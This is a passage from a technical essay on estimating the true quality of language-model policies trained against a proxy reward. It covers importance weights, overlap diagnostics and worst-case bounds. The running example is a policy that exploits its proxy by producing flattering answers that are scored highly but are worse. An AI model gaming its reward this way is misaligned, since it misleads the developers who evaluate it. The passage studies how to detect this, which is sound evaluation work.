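Suppose gold scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each type of answer, and the analyst has 1,000 labels and 10,000 unlabelled outputs. The combined estimate of 0.83 then has a standard error of about 0.004 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.84. The true value is more than 100 standard errors away. Collecting more labels from the labelling policy would only narrow the interval around 0.83.

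The interval is narrower than it would have been without optimization. The same analyst would get a standard error of about 0.006 for the labelling policy itself. For the optimized policy it is 40% smaller, because the labels now correct only 40% of the outputs and the proxy scores the rest with no apparent uncertainty. The estimator treats the proxy's scores for flattering answers as ground truth, which Song and colleagues warn can give narrow intervals centred on the wrong quantity.

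Intervals also become unreliable before coverage disappears. A stress test in *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) steadily worsened overlap, raising the average largest weight from about 15 to 105. The standard error computed for the doubly robust estimator fell from 99% to 71% of the estimator's true variability. In a simulation from *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023), 95% doubly robust intervals missed the true value too often once the lowest labelling probability fell below 0.2. That threshold is specific to the simulation, but it is far higher than the labelling probabilities in a typical language-model evaluation. With 500 labels and 10,000 unlabelled outputs, even an output with a weight of 1 has a labelling probability of about 0.05.

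### Clipping, flattening and relative weights

Statisticians have several standard ways of taming large weights. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which pulls all of them toward 1. Relative weights compare the new policy with a mixture of both policies instead of with the old one:

$$w_{\alpha}=\frac{\pi}{\alpha\pi_0+(1-\alpha)\pi}=\frac{w}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)w},$$

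which can never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$.

None of these can help with an output that has no labels. In the running example, the largest weight on any labelled answer is 1, so capping weights at 10 leaves the estimate at 0.83. Sachdeva and colleagues make the general point that clipping can't fix this failure, because it reduces variance and the failure comes from bias.

The repairs do make a difference when labels are rare. Suppose one in a thousand of the labelling policy's answers was flattering, with the share of polished answers reduced to match, so a flattering answer has a weight of 600. With 1,000 labels and the same spread of gold scores as before, the combined estimator behaves as follows.

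| Treatment of the weights | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Clipped at 100 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Flattened with $\eta=0.5$ | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| Relative, with $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.82 | 0.009 |

The untreated estimate is right on average but nearly useless in any one dataset. About 37% of datasets contain no flattering answer and give roughly 0.83, while another 18% contain two and give roughly −0.07, which is an impossible score. Each repair makes the estimate more precise but moves its average back toward the value it would give with no flattering labels.

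Flattering answers make up 0.001 of the labelled outputs, so clipping the weights at 10 lets them represent at most 0.01 of the new policy's outputs. They actually make up 0.60 of those outputs, leaving the proxy to score the remaining 0.59 without correction. The proxy's error on flattering answers is 0.75, which makes the bias $0.59\times0.75$, or about 0.44. The analyst can compute the 0.59 from the weights, but has only about one label for estimating the 0.75.

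Choosing the cap by trial and error doesn't solve this, because the cap is usually judged by training stability or by an off-policy estimate with the same gap in its data. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), higher caps preserved more of the correction but made the training gradients noisier, and a cap of 0.5 best balanced off-policy metrics with stable training. Choosing a cap this way is sensible for tuning a training run, but it doesn't measure the bias that the cap introduces.

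Trimming goes further and drops the poorly covered cases. Yang and colleagues recommend it, or other methods that move to a population with adequate overlap, and in their simulations it cut the error from 2.11 to 0.19. But their simulated treatment had the same effect on every patient, so dropping patients could not change the right answer. Dropping flattering answers changes the right answer from 0.38 to 0.65, which is the quality of a policy that nobody intends to deploy. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (2023) shows that if the analyst trims but still wants to estimate the original quantity, the estimator needs a further bias correction to stay doubly robust. Without that correction, it is consistent only if the outcome model is right.

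### Retraining the reward model with weights

Reweighting can also be used to train the proxy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a method intended to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, without new labels or new samples for people to compare. A reward model normally learns from pairs of answers written by the starting model. Their method trains a policy against that reward model for a while, retrains the reward model on the same pairs, weighted to resemble the current policy's answers, and then resumes training the policy. Each pair's weight is the product of its two answers' importance weights.

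This requires weak overlap between the current policy and the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues note that softmax outputs guarantee it, but weak overlap also held in the one-in-a-million case. They also prove an error bound for the weighted reward model that grows in proportion to the largest weight. With the 278,496 pairs in their experiments, one term of the bound alone exceeds the maximum possible loss once the largest weight passes about 200 (at 95% confidence). A pair reaches about that weight when each of its two answers is 14 times as likely under the current policy as under the starting model.

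The first test of the method used a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and applied the weights at full strength. Ordinary training stalled, while three rounds of the corrected method came close to the best possible policy. Coverage was good because the starting policy was a broad normal distribution centred on the square of allowed actions, so even a corner was only about 25 times less likely than the centre.

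The language-model experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that the gold model scored above a reference answer. The baseline is PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, except for the largest model, where the baseline and the corrected method both used GRPO, a related algorithm.

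| Task and model | Baseline | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points, and the other rows come from single runs. The method also did well when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. It won 62.9% of comparisons with two stages and 70.4% with three, while PPO won 57.0%. In a longer run, the gains levelled off at about 75% after five stages.

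These improvements in the trained policies are real, but reweighting probably did not cause most of them. To control variance, Ackermann and colleagues used relative weights with $\alpha=0.9$, which cap the ratio at 10, and then flattened them by raising them to the power $\eta=0.001$. As a result, no pair could have a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that the current policy was $e^{100}$ times less likely to produce would keep about 90% of its weight. The researchers suggest that this setting roughly corresponds to averaging the log ratio over an answer's tokens, but for their 106-token chatbot answers, averaging would mean a power of about 0.009, nine times larger.

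The method also changes two other parts of training at each stage. It measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the starting model, which lets the policy travel further, and it resets PPO's value function (a network that predicts future reward). Ackermann and colleagues tested each change separately on summaries with Pythia 1B, with one seed per variant:

| Variant | Win rate (%) |
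|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with the reset | 60.0 |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7 |

Changing only the KL reference, while keeping the original reward model, accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gained. The remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the variation between seeds. The three-stage result allows for a larger effect from the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO helped but did not match their method, so a looser penalty does not fully explain the gain.

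The reported ablations don't include the most useful comparison, a run that retrains the reward model with every weight equal to 1 and keeps everything else the same. A sweep over $\eta$ gives little sign that the strength of the weighting matters. Win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, again with one seed each and with relative weighting turned off.

Ackermann and colleagues measured success by having the gold model score the final policy's own answers. They did not try to estimate that score from the starting model's labels, so even a clear benefit from the weights would not show whether a developer with old labels could estimate it.

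### Overlap that shrinks as data grow

Some recent theory appears not to need strict overlap, the usual requirement that every output's probability of having a label stay above a fixed minimum. It starts from the fact that this requirement can fail even when the labels are a random sample. If a developer has 1,000 labels and keeps generating new outputs, the labelled fraction of the pool falls toward zero, and so does every output's probability of having a label.

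Zhang, Chakrabortty and Bradic (2021), in *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean*, show that valid inference is still possible in this setting, which they call decaying overlap. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that output $y$ in a pool of $M$ outputs has a label. Precision then depends on an effective sample size of

$$\frac{M}{E[1/p(y)]},$$

where the average runs over the whole pool. If 1,000 of 100,000 outputs have labels at random, $p$ is 0.01 everywhere and the effective sample size is 1,000, the number of labels. The theory also allows labelling to favour some outputs over others. Suppose half of the pool has a 1% chance of a label and the other half a 0.01% chance. The developer would expect 505 labels, but the average of $1/p$ is 5,050, so they are worth only about 20.

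If the effective sample size keeps growing and the analyst can estimate the two models well enough, the estimator converges to the true value and its intervals widen to reflect the scarcity of labels. *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* (Testa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the results from averages to other quantities, such as quantiles and regression coefficients. Convergence is slower than the usual square-root rate in the total sample size, but double robustness still holds.

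This is useful when an evaluation has few labels spread thinly over everything the policy does, but it doesn't extend to a region without labels. Testa and colleagues assume that the average of $1/p$ is finite at every sample size, and a single type of answer that is never labelled ($p=0$) makes it infinite. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their setting, where the labelling probability shrinks everywhere at once, from limited overlap, where it approaches zero in particular regions. They need the distribution of $1/p$ to have well-behaved tails, so that a few outputs with extremely small labelling probabilities can't dominate the average.

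A policy that has learned to produce outputs that were rare under the labelling policy is close to the limited-overlap case. If flattering answers made up one in a million of the labelling policy's outputs, $1/p$ would be finite and the formula would still apply. But with 1,000 labels and 10,000 outputs from the optimized policy, the effective sample size would be about 0.003. Generating more outputs from the optimized policy would not raise it, because they would have no labels.

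## How to check whether the labels cover the new policy

Several checks can reveal a coverage gap before anyone relies on the estimate. The checks that take the least work use only the importance weights of the labelled outputs, which the developer has already computed. The others compare the two policies' outputs. It helps to run each check first on a fresh batch of answers from the labelling policy, where any warning must be a false alarm.

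### The average weight

Over the labelling policy's outputs, the raw importance weights should average 1. The labelling probabilities cancel, as they did in the proof of unbiasedness:

$$E_0[w]=\sum_{y:\,\pi_0(y)>0}\pi_0(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\sum_{y:\,\pi_0(y)>0}\pi(y).$$

The result is the share of the optimized policy's outputs that the labelling policy can also produce. In the running example it is $0.70\times(0.10/0.70)+0.30\times1=0.40$. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of this average is about 0.012, so the shortfall from 1 is too large to be due to chance.

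If flattering answers made up one in a million of the old policy's outputs, the average would still be about 0.40 in 999 datasets out of 1,000. The check therefore detects both structural and practical violations but doesn't distinguish them. To find out which kind is present, a developer can sample several million more answers from the old policy and compute their weights, which requires no human ratings. If the average rises to 1, the violation is practical.

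Rescaling the weights to average 1 removes this warning, because the average is then 1 no matter what the labels cover. Landesberg and Narayan rescale before computing their weight diagnostics, so anyone who follows their procedure would need to record the raw average first to see this warning.

An average weight near 1 doesn't prove that the labels cover the new policy. Suppose 0.1% of the old policy's answers are flattering, compared with 60% of the new policy's. A sample of 1,000 labeled old answers has a 37% chance of including exactly one flattering answer. That answer's weight of 600 adds 0.60 to the average, bringing it to 1.0, even though a single label represents 60% of the new policy's outputs.

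Errors in the computed probabilities can also hide a gap by raising the average weight, because exponentiating a log weight enlarges upward errors more than downward ones. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the clone had an effective sample size of 26%. If normally distributed errors in the log weights caused this, the errors had a standard deviation of about 1.16 nats. Errors of that size would nearly double the average weight in the running example, from 0.40 to 0.78.

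### Effective sample size and the largest weights

The effective sample size detects estimates that depend on a handful of labels:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the dataset with one flattering label, the effective sample size is 2.8 out of 1,000. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a minimum of 30% of the number of labels, which keeps the variance within about 3.3 times that of equally weighted labels.

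The effective sample size can't reveal a shortfall in the average weight, because multiplying every weight by a constant leaves it unchanged. In the original running example, where no labelled answer is flattering, it is $400^2/314$, or 509 out of 1,000. That is well above the suggested minimum, although the labels cover only 40% of the new policy's outputs. The figure is high because there are plenty of labels for plain and polished answers, and the formula ignores all other answers.

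The tail index describes how quickly large weights become rare. If the probability of a weight above $t$ falls in proportion to $t^{-a}$, the index is $a$, and the variance is finite only when $a$ is greater than 2. The usual estimate, due to Hill, uses the $k$ largest weights $w_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge w_{(k)}$:

$$\frac{1}{\hat a}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{w_{(j)}}{w_{(k)}}.$$

Landesberg and Narayan vary $k$ between about 1% and 5% of the sample and look for a stable value. They treat an index below 2 as a warning and advise against drawing any conclusions from old data if the index is below 1.

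An index below 1 would mean the weights had an infinite average, but true importance weights never average more than 1. An estimate below 1 therefore suggests that the probabilities contain errors, or that the log weights are so spread out that even the largest in the sample are far below the largest possible. In the running example, the labelled outputs have only two distinct weights and no long tail, so this check shows no problem either.

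### Comparing new outputs with labelled ones

The new policy's own outputs provide more direct evidence. If the developer can compute the old model's probability of each new output, the uncovered share at a chosen cap $C$ is

$$\hat\varepsilon(C)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{w(\tilde y_j)>C\},$$

the fraction of new outputs whose weight exceeds the cap. An output that the old policy can't produce counts as uncovered at any cap.

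For everything else, the answer depends on $C$. Under the normal tilt at 3 nats, 61% of new outputs have a weight above 10, 26% above 100 and 5.5% above 1,000. Susmann and colleagues face the same choice in medical studies and let the probability threshold that defines poor overlap vary instead of fixing it at zero. The number of labels can help guide the choice of $C$. If a group of answers makes up 10% of the new policy's outputs and has weight 100, it makes up 0.1% of the old policy's outputs, so 1,000 labels include about one of them.

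A classifier can estimate these weights without either model's probabilities. The developer trains it to tell the new model's outputs from the old model's, using equal numbers of each, and tests it on outputs held out from training. If the classifier assigns probability $q$ to an output being from the new model, the estimated weight for that output is $q/(1-q)$.

High classifier accuracy is evidence against overlap. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* proves that if every item has at least probability $\eta$ of belonging to each group, no classifier's accuracy can exceed $1-\eta$. Weights between 1/10 and 10 correspond to $\eta=1/11$, so the limit is 91%. A related bound applies when only some outputs have weights in that range. Even the best classifier errs on at least one in eleven of those outputs, so if its accuracy on the whole pool is $A$, they make up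 at most $11(1-A)$ of the pool. At 99% accuracy, that is at most 11%.

Low accuracy is much weaker evidence for overlap. In the running example, the best possible classifier is right 80% of the time, which is under the limit, yet 60% of the new outputs have no labelled counterpart. The individual predictions are more useful, because a good classifier would give every flattering answer a probability close to 1 of being new. However, a poor classifier might miss the flattery, and a very sensitive one might separate the policies by a trivial change in formatting.

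The developer can make a rougher comparison with embeddings by measuring the distance from each of the new policy's answers to the nearest labelled answer. They then set a cutoff that 95% of fresh answers from the policy that produced the labelled ones fall within. If far more than 5% of the new policy's answers lie beyond the cutoff, the labels probably don't cover them. But an embedding that mainly captures topic would place a flattering answer close to a plain answer to the same question, so the comparison would miss the difference.

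The simplest comparison uses proxy scores. Landesberg and Narayan measure the share of new outputs whose judge scores fall outside the range of the labelled ones. They don't report absolute quality if this share exceeds 5% and the fitted relation between judge scores and gold scores is flat at the edge of the range. In the running example the share is 60%, because flattering answers score 0.95 and no labelled answer scores above 0.75.

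This check suits optimized policies because optimization raises scores. For best-of-$n$ with $m$ labels, the expected share of new outputs above the highest labelled score is $n/(m+n)$, assuming every prompt has the same distribution of scores. With 1,000 labels, that is 1.6% for $n=16$, 6% for $n=64$ and 20% for $n=256$.

The range check would miss the problem if flattering answers scored 0.75, the same as polished ones. Comparing the whole distribution of scores is safer. Landesberg and Narayan do this with the Bhattacharyya affinity. They sort scores into bins, multiply the two policies' shares in each bin, and add up the square roots of these products. Identical distributions have an affinity of 1, and the suggested minimum is 0.85. The affinity is 0.56 in the running example, and it would be 0.78, still below the minimum, if flattering answers scored 0.75.

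### Typicality coverage and a floor on the standard error

Landesberg and Narayan propose target-typicality coverage, the share of old outputs that would be typical of the new policy. An answer's average surprisal is minus its log-probability divided by its number of tokens. The developer computes this under the new policy for that policy's own answers and finds the value that 90% of them don't exceed. Typicality coverage is the share of old answers whose average surprisal under the new policy doesn't exceed that value either. Two identical policies would give 90%, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend at least 70% before relying on reweighted data.

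They connect this measure to a lower bound on the standard error. Take any region $R$ of outputs, and let $\alpha$ be the new policy's share of outputs in $R$ and $\beta$ the old policy's share. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest standard deviation of the gold score for a fixed output in $R$, which reflects disagreement among raters. For a fixed output, the weight and the proxy score don't vary, so the variance of a term $w(g-f)$ in the correction is at least

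$$\operatorname{Var}\big(w(g-f)\big)\;\ge\; E_0\big[w^2\operatorname{Var}(g\mid y)\big]\;\ge\;\sigma^2E_0\big[w^2\mathbf 1_R\big].$$

Inside $R$, the weights average $\alpha/\beta$ under the old policy. Write $\chi^2$ for their variance there, divided by the square of that average. The average squared weight inside $R$ is then $(\alpha/\beta)^2(1+\chi^2)$, and multiplying by the old policy's share $\beta$ gives $E_0[w^2\mathbf 1_R]=(\alpha^2/\beta)(1+\chi^2)$. Dividing the variance by the number of labels $n$ and taking the square root gives

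$$\mathrm{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Landesberg and Narayan state the bound for weighted averages of gold scores, and the same argument covers the weighted correction.

Suppose $\sigma=0.2$ and there are 1,000 labels, so the first factor is 0.0063. If flattering answers make up 60% of new outputs and one in a thousand old ones, the second factor is $0.6/\sqrt{0.001}$, or 19, and the floor is 0.12. The actual standard error in this case was 0.47, because the floor includes only rating noise, not the much larger effect of chance variation in how many flattering answers are in the sample. If only one in a million old outputs is flattering, the floor rises to 3.8, almost four times the width of the score range.

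The lower bound on the standard error holds for the true weights. Clipping or smoothing the weights can bring the standard error below the bound, but this introduces bias. The standard error that an analyst computes from one dataset can also fall below the bound, as it did for the narrow interval around 0.83.

Typicality coverage can also miss the kind of gap in the running example. Suppose the three types of answer are equally predictable word for word, and the new policy writes plain and polished answers the same way the old one did, but writes plain ones a seventh as often. This adds 1.95 nats to a plain answer's total surprisal, which over 500 tokens is 0.004 nats per token, too little to matter. About 90% of old answers would count as typical and the check would pass, although 60% of the new policy's answers are of a type that no human has rated. The check misses these answers because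 it only tests whether the new policy might write the old outputs, while the estimate depends on whether the old policy might have written the new ones.

### A benchmark of the checks

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. The labelling policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. They compared it with four other policies: a clone with a different random seed, the same model with a modified prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version instructed to confuse and mislead users. GPT-5's ratings of every answer were the gold scores, and GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge. They ran 13 estimators at five sample sizes and five labelled fractions, with 50 repetitions of each combination.

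To stabilize the weights, they fitted smoothed weights that rise or fall with the judge score, then chose the combination of these and a set of equal weights that minimized variance. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how much poor overlap raises the error floor.

| Policy | Raw effective share | After stabilizing | Raw tail index | Typicality coverage | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
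| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 1.08 | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.56 | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.32 | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.13 | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% for the three policies that differed from the labelling policy. But the weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, which is about chance. Averaging calibrated judge scores over new answers, without weights, ranked 94% correctly, though its estimates of absolute quality depend on the calibration holding for each policy.

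Smoothing the weights produced the high effective sample size. An effective sample size of 84.6% means the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.43 around their average of 1. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so these weights can move the estimate at most 0.21 away from the old policy's plain average. Landesberg and Narayan put the unhelpful policy at about 0.48 and the others near 0.75, a difference of 0.27, so those weights could not have given the right answer with any set of judge scores. Effective sample size therefore indicates coverage only when the analyst computes it from the raw weights.

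Landesberg and Narayan's figures suggest that low typicality coverage played a small part in the failure, although they attribute much of it to coverage. If the error factor is the product of the last two terms in the bound, as the formula implies, coverage contributes a factor of $0.9/\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 2.1, for the larger model and only 1.3 for the modified prompt. The rest comes from uneven weights within the typical region. Of the three policies other than the clone, the modified prompt had the worst error factor despite having the best coverage. Raw effective sample size, which is under 1% for all three, was already enough to distinguish them from the clone.

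The clone's results cast doubt on the probabilities themselves. The clone is identical to the labelling policy, yet on raw weights it fails the suggested thresholds for both effective sample size and tail index, and its typicality coverage is 80% instead of the expected 90%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that the hosting service's calculations vary between calls and that rounding errors accumulate over long answers. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate this problem from poor coverage.

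A simulation with exact probabilities shows that poor coverage alone can make the weighted estimate inaccurate. The simulation generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with three sizes of shift between the policies. For the two larger shifts, typicality coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, and the error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The error of the unweighted method stayed near 0.01.

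Landesberg and Narayan chose the 70% threshold for about 5,000 samples and quality differences of 0.02, so it needs adjusting for other uses. With $\sigma=0.2$ and perfectly even weights in the typical region, their bound would allow a 0.02 difference to be detected at only about 25% coverage. If the weights are uneven, 70% might not be enough.

The benchmark is also only a partial guide to optimized policies. Its policies differed in model or prompt, and none had been trained against the judge. Its weighted estimates also failed visibly. With the unhelpful policy excluded, their nominal 95% intervals were so wide that they contained the true value 98% to 99% of the time. The interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width, averaged 0.57 with stabilized weights and 0.05 for the unweighted method. A developer would notice intervals that wide, but would see nothing wrong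 with the interval of 0.82 to 0.84 in the running example.

### Long answers and the choice of groups

Exact-text overlap is nearly impossible to establish for long answers. The KL divergence is an average of log weights, so if no weight exceeds $C$, the divergence is at most $\log C$. A cap of 10 limits it to 2.3 nats for an answer of any length, so over 500 tokens the policies can differ by only 0.0046 nats per token on average.

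*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* extends this limit to any data with many features. For overlap to hold, each feature must on average add almost no new information about which group an item came from. Tests on the data can therefore show that overlap is worse than a stated level, but passing them doesn't establish that overlap meets that level.

But many differences between texts have nothing to do with quality. The same paper points out that overlap on a summary of the features can be enough if the summary contains everything relevant to the outcome. In Landesberg and Narayan's simulation, for example, the outcome depended only on the first token, so weights based on that token alone would have worked equally well at every length, while weights for whole sequences became useless.

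Nobody knows the right summary for real answers, and a convenient one can make every check pass even when the estimate is wrong. Suppose an analyst sorts the answers in the running example into two groups, plain and elaborate, and counts both polished and flattering answers as elaborate. Elaborate answers make up 30% of old outputs and 90% of new ones, so their weight is 3. The average weight is now exactly 1, and the effective sample size is 37% of the labels, above the suggested minimum. The combined estimate is 0.80, but the true value is still 0.38.

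Grouping by exact text would have the opposite effect and make almost every new answer look uncovered. A sensible grouping puts answers together only if the proxy's average error on them is the same under both policies. The old labels can't test this for elaborate answers, because none of the labeled answers is flattering. But a developer who reads a few dozen of the new policy's highest-scoring answers would probably notice the flattery.

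## Bounds on true quality when only the score range is known

If the labels cover only 40% of the new policy's outputs, a developer can still bound its average gold score. The labels determine how much the covered outputs contribute to the average, and the rating scale limits how much the rest can add.

Let $C$ be the set of outputs that the labelling policy can produce. The optimized policy's average gold score splits into two sums:

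$$V=\underbrace{\sum_{y\in C}\pi(y)\,m(y)}_{V_C}+\sum_{y\notin C}\pi(y)\,m(y).$$

The covered part, $V_C$, is what the weighted average of the gold labels estimates. No label bears on the second sum. But every $m(y)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities in that sum add up to the uncovered share $\varepsilon$, so the sum itself lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$V_C\;\le\;V\;\le\;V_C+\varepsilon.$$

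In the running example, $V_C=0.05+0.21=0.26$ and $\varepsilon=0.60$, which gives an interval from 0.26 to 0.86. This interval contains the true value of 0.38 and all four of the earlier estimates, which disagreed widely. The interval shrinks to a point if the labels cover everything and widens to the full score range, 0 to 1, if they cover nothing.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) makes the same split for off-policy evaluation in general. It proves that the estimated interval, widened by any small margin, contains the true value with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies the idea to estimating how a different way of assigning conference reviewers would have worked. It computes the average twice, first replacing every missing rating with the lowest possible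 rating and then with the highest. The same procedure can handle answers that raters skipped.

### Why the data cannot narrow the interval

Econometricians call an interval sharp if every value in it is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. To prove that this one is sharp, pick any value $v$ between $V_C$ and $V_C+\varepsilon$, and let

$$s=\frac{v-V_C}{\varepsilon},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that raters would give each uncovered output a score of 1 with probability $s$ and a score of 0 otherwise. The policy's true average is then $V_C+\varepsilon s=v$.

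The labelled sample contains no uncovered outputs, so its distribution is the same for every $s$. The proxy scores and importance weights depend only on the text and the two models, so they don't vary with $s$ either. A developer therefore can't tell from the data whether $s=0.2$ and the true average is 0.38, or $s=0.95$ and the true average is 0.83.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the general form of this proof. As with any structural violation, more labels from the old policy would not change the width of the bounds.

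It may seem that the proxy should help, since it scores every flattering answer and was off by only 0.05 on the answers that people rated. Repeating the calculation with the proxy shows that it doesn't. In expectation, the combined estimator equals the covered part plus the proxy's total on uncovered outputs, $V_C+\sum_{y\notin C}\pi(y)f(y)$. The true value differs from this by

$$\sum_{y\notin C}\pi(y)\big(m(y)-f(y)\big).$$

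Since $m(y)$ can be anything from 0 to 1, this difference can be as low as $-\sum_{y\notin C}\pi(y)f(y)$ and as high as $\varepsilon-\sum_{y\notin C}\pi(y)f(y)$. Adding these limits to the estimate cancels $f$ and leaves the same interval, $V_C$ to $V_C+\varepsilon$. In the running example, the estimate is 0.83 and the proxy score of 0.95 could be up to 0.95 too high or 0.05 too low, so the limits are $0.83-0.60\times0.95=0.26$ and $0.83+0.60\times0.05=0.86$.

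The same is true of any other proxy, even a perfect one, because flattering answers have no labels that could confirm the proxy is perfect. A proxy can narrow the interval only if we also assume a limit on its error on unlabelled outputs.

The proxy makes the ends of the interval more precise. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 unlabelled outputs and the same spread of gold scores as before, the standard error of the lower end falls from about 0.010 without the proxy to 0.005 with it. The gap between the ends stays at 0.60.

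### Why these bounds can be informative

Worst-case bounds have a reputation for being useless. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Cochran used them in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because the results were so conservative. Manski returned to the idea in 1989, with examples such as estimating how many homeless people have a home six months later when researchers can find only some of the people they first interviewed. Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990 independently derived such bounds for treatment effects.

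These bounds have a reputation for being wide mostly because of their use on treatment effects. Suppose a fraction $p$ of patients took a drug, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and doctors chose who got the drug for reasons that nobody recorded. We don't know how the remaining $1-p$ would have done on the drug, so the interval for the average outcome if everyone took it has width $1-p$. Likewise, the interval for the average outcome if nobody took it has width $p$. The interval for the difference then has width $(1-p)+p=1$, however many patients there are.

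That interval always includes zero, because the data can never rule out that the drug helped nobody or that it harmed nobody. It helped nobody if everyone who took it would have had a perfect outcome without it, and everyone who went without would have had the worst possible outcome with it. It harmed nobody in the opposite case.

Missing overlap is a milder problem if the records contain everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. An untreated patient can then stand in for a treated one with the same record, so outcomes are unknown only for patients whose records have no match in the other group. Susmann and colleagues show that the width of the interval for the treatment effect equals the share of such patients. The interval excludes zero when this share is small compared with the effect among everyone else.

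The bounds do not require the overlap assumption, but they still require the assumption of equal expected scores, which for language models serves the same purpose as complete records. Without it, the old labels would provide no information about the new policy, and the interval would run from 0 to 1 even if both policies produced the same outputs.

### When the bounds show that training helped

The developer usually wants to know whether the new policy is better than the old one. In the running example, the labelling policy averages 0.56 and the bounds for the new policy are 0.26 and 0.86. The change in quality could be anything from −0.30 to +0.30, so the bounds don't determine whether the new policy is better.

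Let $V_0$ be the labelling policy's average gold score and $\bar m_C$ the average gold score of the new policy's covered outputs, so that $V_C=(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar m_C$. Training certainly helped if the lower end of the interval is above $V_0$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar m_C>V_0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\varepsilon<1-\frac{V_0}{\bar m_C}.$$

Because the interval is sharp, nothing weaker will do. If $\varepsilon$ is any larger, some assignment of scores to the uncovered outputs fits the data and makes the new policy no better than the old. For $V_0=0.56$ the largest tolerable uncovered shares are:

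| Average gold score of covered outputs | Largest uncovered share |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.44 |

The covered outputs in the running example average 0.65, so the developer could claim an improvement only if flattering answers made up less than about 14% of outputs. They make up 60%, so even a perfect score on every covered output would not support the claim.

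The condition for showing that training did harm is that the upper end lies below $V_0$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar m_C+\varepsilon<V_0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\varepsilon<\frac{V_0-\bar m_C}{1-\bar m_C}.$$

These bounds can't show that training lowered true quality, whatever the uncovered share, if the covered outputs are at least as good as the old policy's average. That is the case here (0.65 against 0.56). Training lowered the true average to 0.38, but all of the damage is in answers that nobody has rated. A policy that has learned to exploit its proxy may often keep giving ordinary answers of the same quality while adding a new kind of answer that is worse.

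Comparing two optimized policies can be easier than comparing either with the labelling policy, because some of their unknown outputs are the same. Suppose training continues, and a later checkpoint gives plain answers 5% of the time, polished answers 25% and flattering answers 70%. Its own interval is 0.20 to 0.90, which overlaps almost entirely with 0.26 to 0.86. Subtracting one interval from the other would put the change between −0.66 and +0.64. But if flattering answers have the same unknown average score $s$ under both checkpoints, the change is

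$$(0.20+0.70s)-(0.26+0.60s)=-0.06+0.10s,$$

which lies between −0.06 and +0.04. The extra training changed quality very little either way, and it helped only if flattering answers average more than 0.6. In general, the width of the interval for a difference depends on how far the two policies differ on uncovered outputs, and whatever they share there cancels.

### Bounds when labels are rare

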